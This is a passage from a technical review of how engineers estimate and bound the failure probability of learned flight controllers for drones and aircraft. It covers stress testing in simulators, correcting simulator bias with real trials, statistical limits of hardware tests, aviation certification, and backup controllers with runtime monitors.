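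Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing it. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a failure in these tests as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The software's internal state was hidden, so Lee and colleagues had the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds reproduce the same encounter, so developers could replay each failure. A second version of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which only one fails. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it replaces, and a drone developer could use it to compare a policy before and after retraining. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory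 Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues found more failures, and more probable ones, in airliner navigation software than their baseline methods did.

A controller's failure probability is the total probability of all the paths that lead to failure, so the most likely path is not enough to estimate it. For example, 1,000 different paths with a probability of one in 100 million each add up to one in 100,000, which is ten times the probability of a single path at one in a million. A search that finds no failures also does not prove that the controller is safe. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore judges a program that generates failures by three measures: how many of its simulations are real failures, how closely they match the common failures, and how much of the full range of failures they cover.

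Recent searches for drone failures concentrate on obstacles and air traffic. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) trains a fast model to predict how close a drone will come to the obstacles in a test course, and runs the slow simulator only on courses where the predicted distance is small. It ranked first against the entries in the 2024 and 2025 drone-testing competitions, and second against those in the 2026 competition. The method did not consistently make the drones' flight paths more diverse, so several of its test cases may expose the same weakness. *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer* (2026) looks for failures in a simulated traffic system for many drones, using a program that learns which drone to disturb, and how, to make the whole system unstable.

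### Precise estimates from an inaccurate simulator

All these methods estimate the failure probability in the simulator. The error in the real one has two parts:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}} = (\hat{p}_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{sim}}) + (p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}}).$$

Simulating more flights reduces the sampling error but not the error caused by differences between the simulator and real flight. Suppose again that controller B loses control once in 100 hours in the simulator and once in 10 hours of real flight. A million simulated ten-minute flights would give a failure probability of about 1 in 600, with a standard error of 2.5% of that value, but the probability in real flight would be ten times as high.

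Correcting this with importance weights requires knowing both the simulator's distribution $q$ and the real one $p$, and *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) points out that nobody knows either exactly. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that a road traffic simulator can match the overall statistics and still miss the kinds of collision that kill people.

Engineers can check a simulator's failure rate against real trials only if failures are common. In an example from *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a vehicle fails in 17 of 500 real trials (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator does not pass a test that allows a gap of two percentage points, because 500 real trials are too few to rule out a larger gap. It passes after a revision that raises its failures to 58. At a real failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the same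 test would pass a simulator in which the vehicle never fails. The paper calls for a Bayesian method instead when failures are rare.

Another approach is to bound the error in the simulator's physics. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a bound that covers every state and command and holds with a stated probability. Such a bound would help with a wrong motor model, but engineers could not use it to estimate how often gusts occur.

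### Combining many simulated flights with a few real ones

A few real trials can correct the average of many simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run each real trial again in simulation under matching conditions. With $N$ simulated results $f_j$ and $n$ pairs of a real result $Y_i$ and its simulated counterpart $f_i$, the simplest version of their estimate is

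$$\hat{p}_{\text{real}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i).$$

If 2% of 100,000 simulated flights fail, the uncorrected estimate of the failure rate is 2%. If 3 of 50 real flights fail but only 1 of their 50 simulated copies does, the real failure rate in that sample is 4 percentage points higher than the simulated one. Adding this correction to the 2% gives an estimate of 6%.

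How many real trials a simulator can save depends on how well it predicts the results of individual trials. Badithela and colleagues tested robot arms that picked up objects, using 60 paired trials. Their method saved over 25% of the real trials when the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and over 20% when it was 0.59. When the correlation was about zero, the method saved none, however many simulations they added.

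Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the limit for a similar estimate. With $k$ extra simulations and a correlation of $\rho$, its variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\text{Var}(Y).$$

If simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.72, even unlimited simulation leaves 48% of the variance in the estimate. At a correlation of 0.9, it leaves 19%. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) argue that existing methods do not turn more simulation into proportionally better estimates of real performance. They propose using a set of varied simulators to predict whether the next real trial will come out above or below the running average, and giving the trial more weight the more confident the prediction is. They prove that this improves on a plain average only if the reduction in variance exceeds the square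 of the bias that the unequal weights introduce.

None of this helps much in estimating rare failures, and Luo and colleagues note that extreme outcomes are not the focus of their work. Suppose a drone makes 100 real flights, and no failure occurs in them or in their simulated copies. The correction is then zero, but real flights could still fail up to 3% of the time in ways that the simulator misses, and running more simulated flights, however many, would not lower this figure.

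A more promising use of real flights is to stage the dangerous event. If weather records show that a violent gust occurs in 1 of 1,000 flights, and a drone survives 300 such gusts from a fan, then gusts cause a crash in at most about 1 of 100,000 flights. Showing this without staging gusts would take 300,000 ordinary flights. However, the staged gusts must resemble real ones, and the result covers only a cause the engineers already know about.

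### Hardware trials and aviation requirements

The table gives 95% upper bounds on the failure probability for some of the real flights described earlier. The bounds assume that the flights in each row are independent trials of one controller under the same conditions.

| Trial | Failures | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, recovery without disturbance | 0 of 10 | 26% |
| Liu and colleagues, adaptive policy | 0 of 15 | 18% |
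| Wu and colleagues, gap rolled by up to 60 degrees | 1 of 30 | 15% |
| X-15-3 before its last flight, loss of the aircraft | 0 of 64 | 4.6% |

These trials show that the controllers work on hardware, which was their purpose, but they can't show that failures are rare. For example, the X-15-3 flew 64 times without a loss, but that record was compatible with losing one aircraft in every 22 flights. Pilots had briefly lost roll control on two of those flights, which was a better warning than the number of crashes.

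Aviation requirements usually limit the number of failures per flight hour. For large airliners, the customary limit for a failure that would destroy the aircraft is about one in a billion flight hours. Small drones have looser limits, which depend on where they fly and whom they could hit. The main figure-eight test of SimpleFlight lasted 165 seconds for each policy. If a policy doesn't fail in that time, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is one failure every 55 seconds. At the same confidence level, showing a rate below one in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

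For conventional aircraft, manufacturers combine the measured failure rates of parts with an argument about redundancy instead of flying that long. If three independent computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, for example, the chance of all three failing in the same hour is one in a billion. Three copies of the same neural network don't provide this protection, because they give the same wrong answer to the same input. For conventional software, regulators require developers to trace each part of the code to a written requirement and to test it, rather than asking for a failure rate, but nobody can trace an individual network weight to a requirement.

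The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, have both published plans for approving machine learning. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. EASA's guidance from the same year covers only models whose weights are fixed at approval, which would exclude policies that retrain in flight, like those of El Mabsout and Pan and their colleagues. Each update to such a policy also creates a new controller, so earlier flights no longer count as trials of the current one.

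Engineers can also divide the argument into parts. *ScenicProver* (2025) uses simulation to bound the probability that parts of a system meet their specifications, and combines the results into a bound for the whole. In one example, a drone has to stay at least a metre from a wall and the floor. Its sensors are accurate to within 0.3 metres under their rated conditions, and its actuators are rated for crosswinds of up to 5 metres per second. If stronger crosswinds occur in 1 of 1,000 flights, the argument cannot show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, however reliable the parts are in lighter winds. The drone must stay on the ground in such winds unless something else keeps it safe.

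### Backup controllers

One such safeguard is a simpler backup controller. A monitor tracks whether the drone's state is inside a region that engineers have checked in advance. The learned controller flies the drone as long as the state stays inside. When the drone is about to leave the region, the monitor switches to the backup, which brings the drone back inside or lands it.

The engineers then no longer have to show that the network is safe in every situation. They have to show that the monitor switches in time and that the backup can recover from any state in which it may take over:

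$$p_F \le P(\text{monitor switches too late or not at all}) + \mathbb{E}[\text{handovers per flight}] \times P(\text{backup fails after a handover}).$$

If the network triggers a handover once in 100 flights and the backup fails in 1 of 1,000 handovers, the second term is 1 in 100,000. Engineers would need 300,000 complete flights without a failure to confirm that figure. If they instead test the backup directly by starting the drone at the edge of the region, they need about 3,000 handovers without a failure, plus enough ordinary flights to measure how often handovers occur.

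The region must contain only states from which recovery is possible. To study such sets of starting states, Dietrich and colleagues take a candidate set from a simplified model, search it for failures with a more realistic model, and bound the probability that a flight starting inside it fails. A conventional backup controller is also easier to analyse than a network.

For a drone that descends at speed $v$ and can brake with an upward acceleration of $a$ after a delay of $d$, the lowest safe height for a handover is

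$$h = v\,d + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A drone that hovers at 34% thrust can brake at about 19 metres per second squared. At a descent speed of 5 metres per second and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the backup has to take over at least 1.16 metres above the ground. With the drained battery from the earlier example, the drone hovers at 42% thrust and brakes at only 13.5 metres per second squared, so the backup has to take over at 1.42 metres or higher. If the engineers checked the region with a full battery and set the limit at 1.2 metres, the drone would hit the ground near the end of a flight, even though the monitor and the backup both worked as designed.

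The simulator's errors therefore still matter, though mostly at the edge of the region. The monitor can also fail at the same time as the network if both use the same sensors. For example, if a monitor relied on the optical-flow sensor of Zhao and colleagues' drone, it and the network could both misjudge the distance to a wall. A backup also uses the same motors as the network, so it may not help when one breaks.

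A simple backup can be worse than the network it replaces. In the 2017 simulation that started a quadrotor in random orientations, the conventional controller hit the ground far more often than the learned one. If a monitor waited until the drone was upside down, switching to the conventional controller would make a crash more likely. Switching earlier avoids this but interrupts more flights that the network would have completed safely. It also limits the network to gentle manoeuvres, where it has the least advantage.

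A human can serve as the backup. In the interception flights of van Hamersveld and colleagues, pilots took over to prevent collisions. The best-known example on a full-size aircraft is the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified to fly experimental control software. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off, but according to DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the programme, they did not have to during the dogfights.

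DARPA counted 21 test flights in that period. Even 21 flights without a failure would leave an upper bound of 13% on the chance of failure per flight. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing, so the flights did not all test the same controller. Safety depended largely on the pilots and on the limits within which the software was allowed to fly. A small drone has no pilot on board, so its automatic monitor has to recognise danger by itself.
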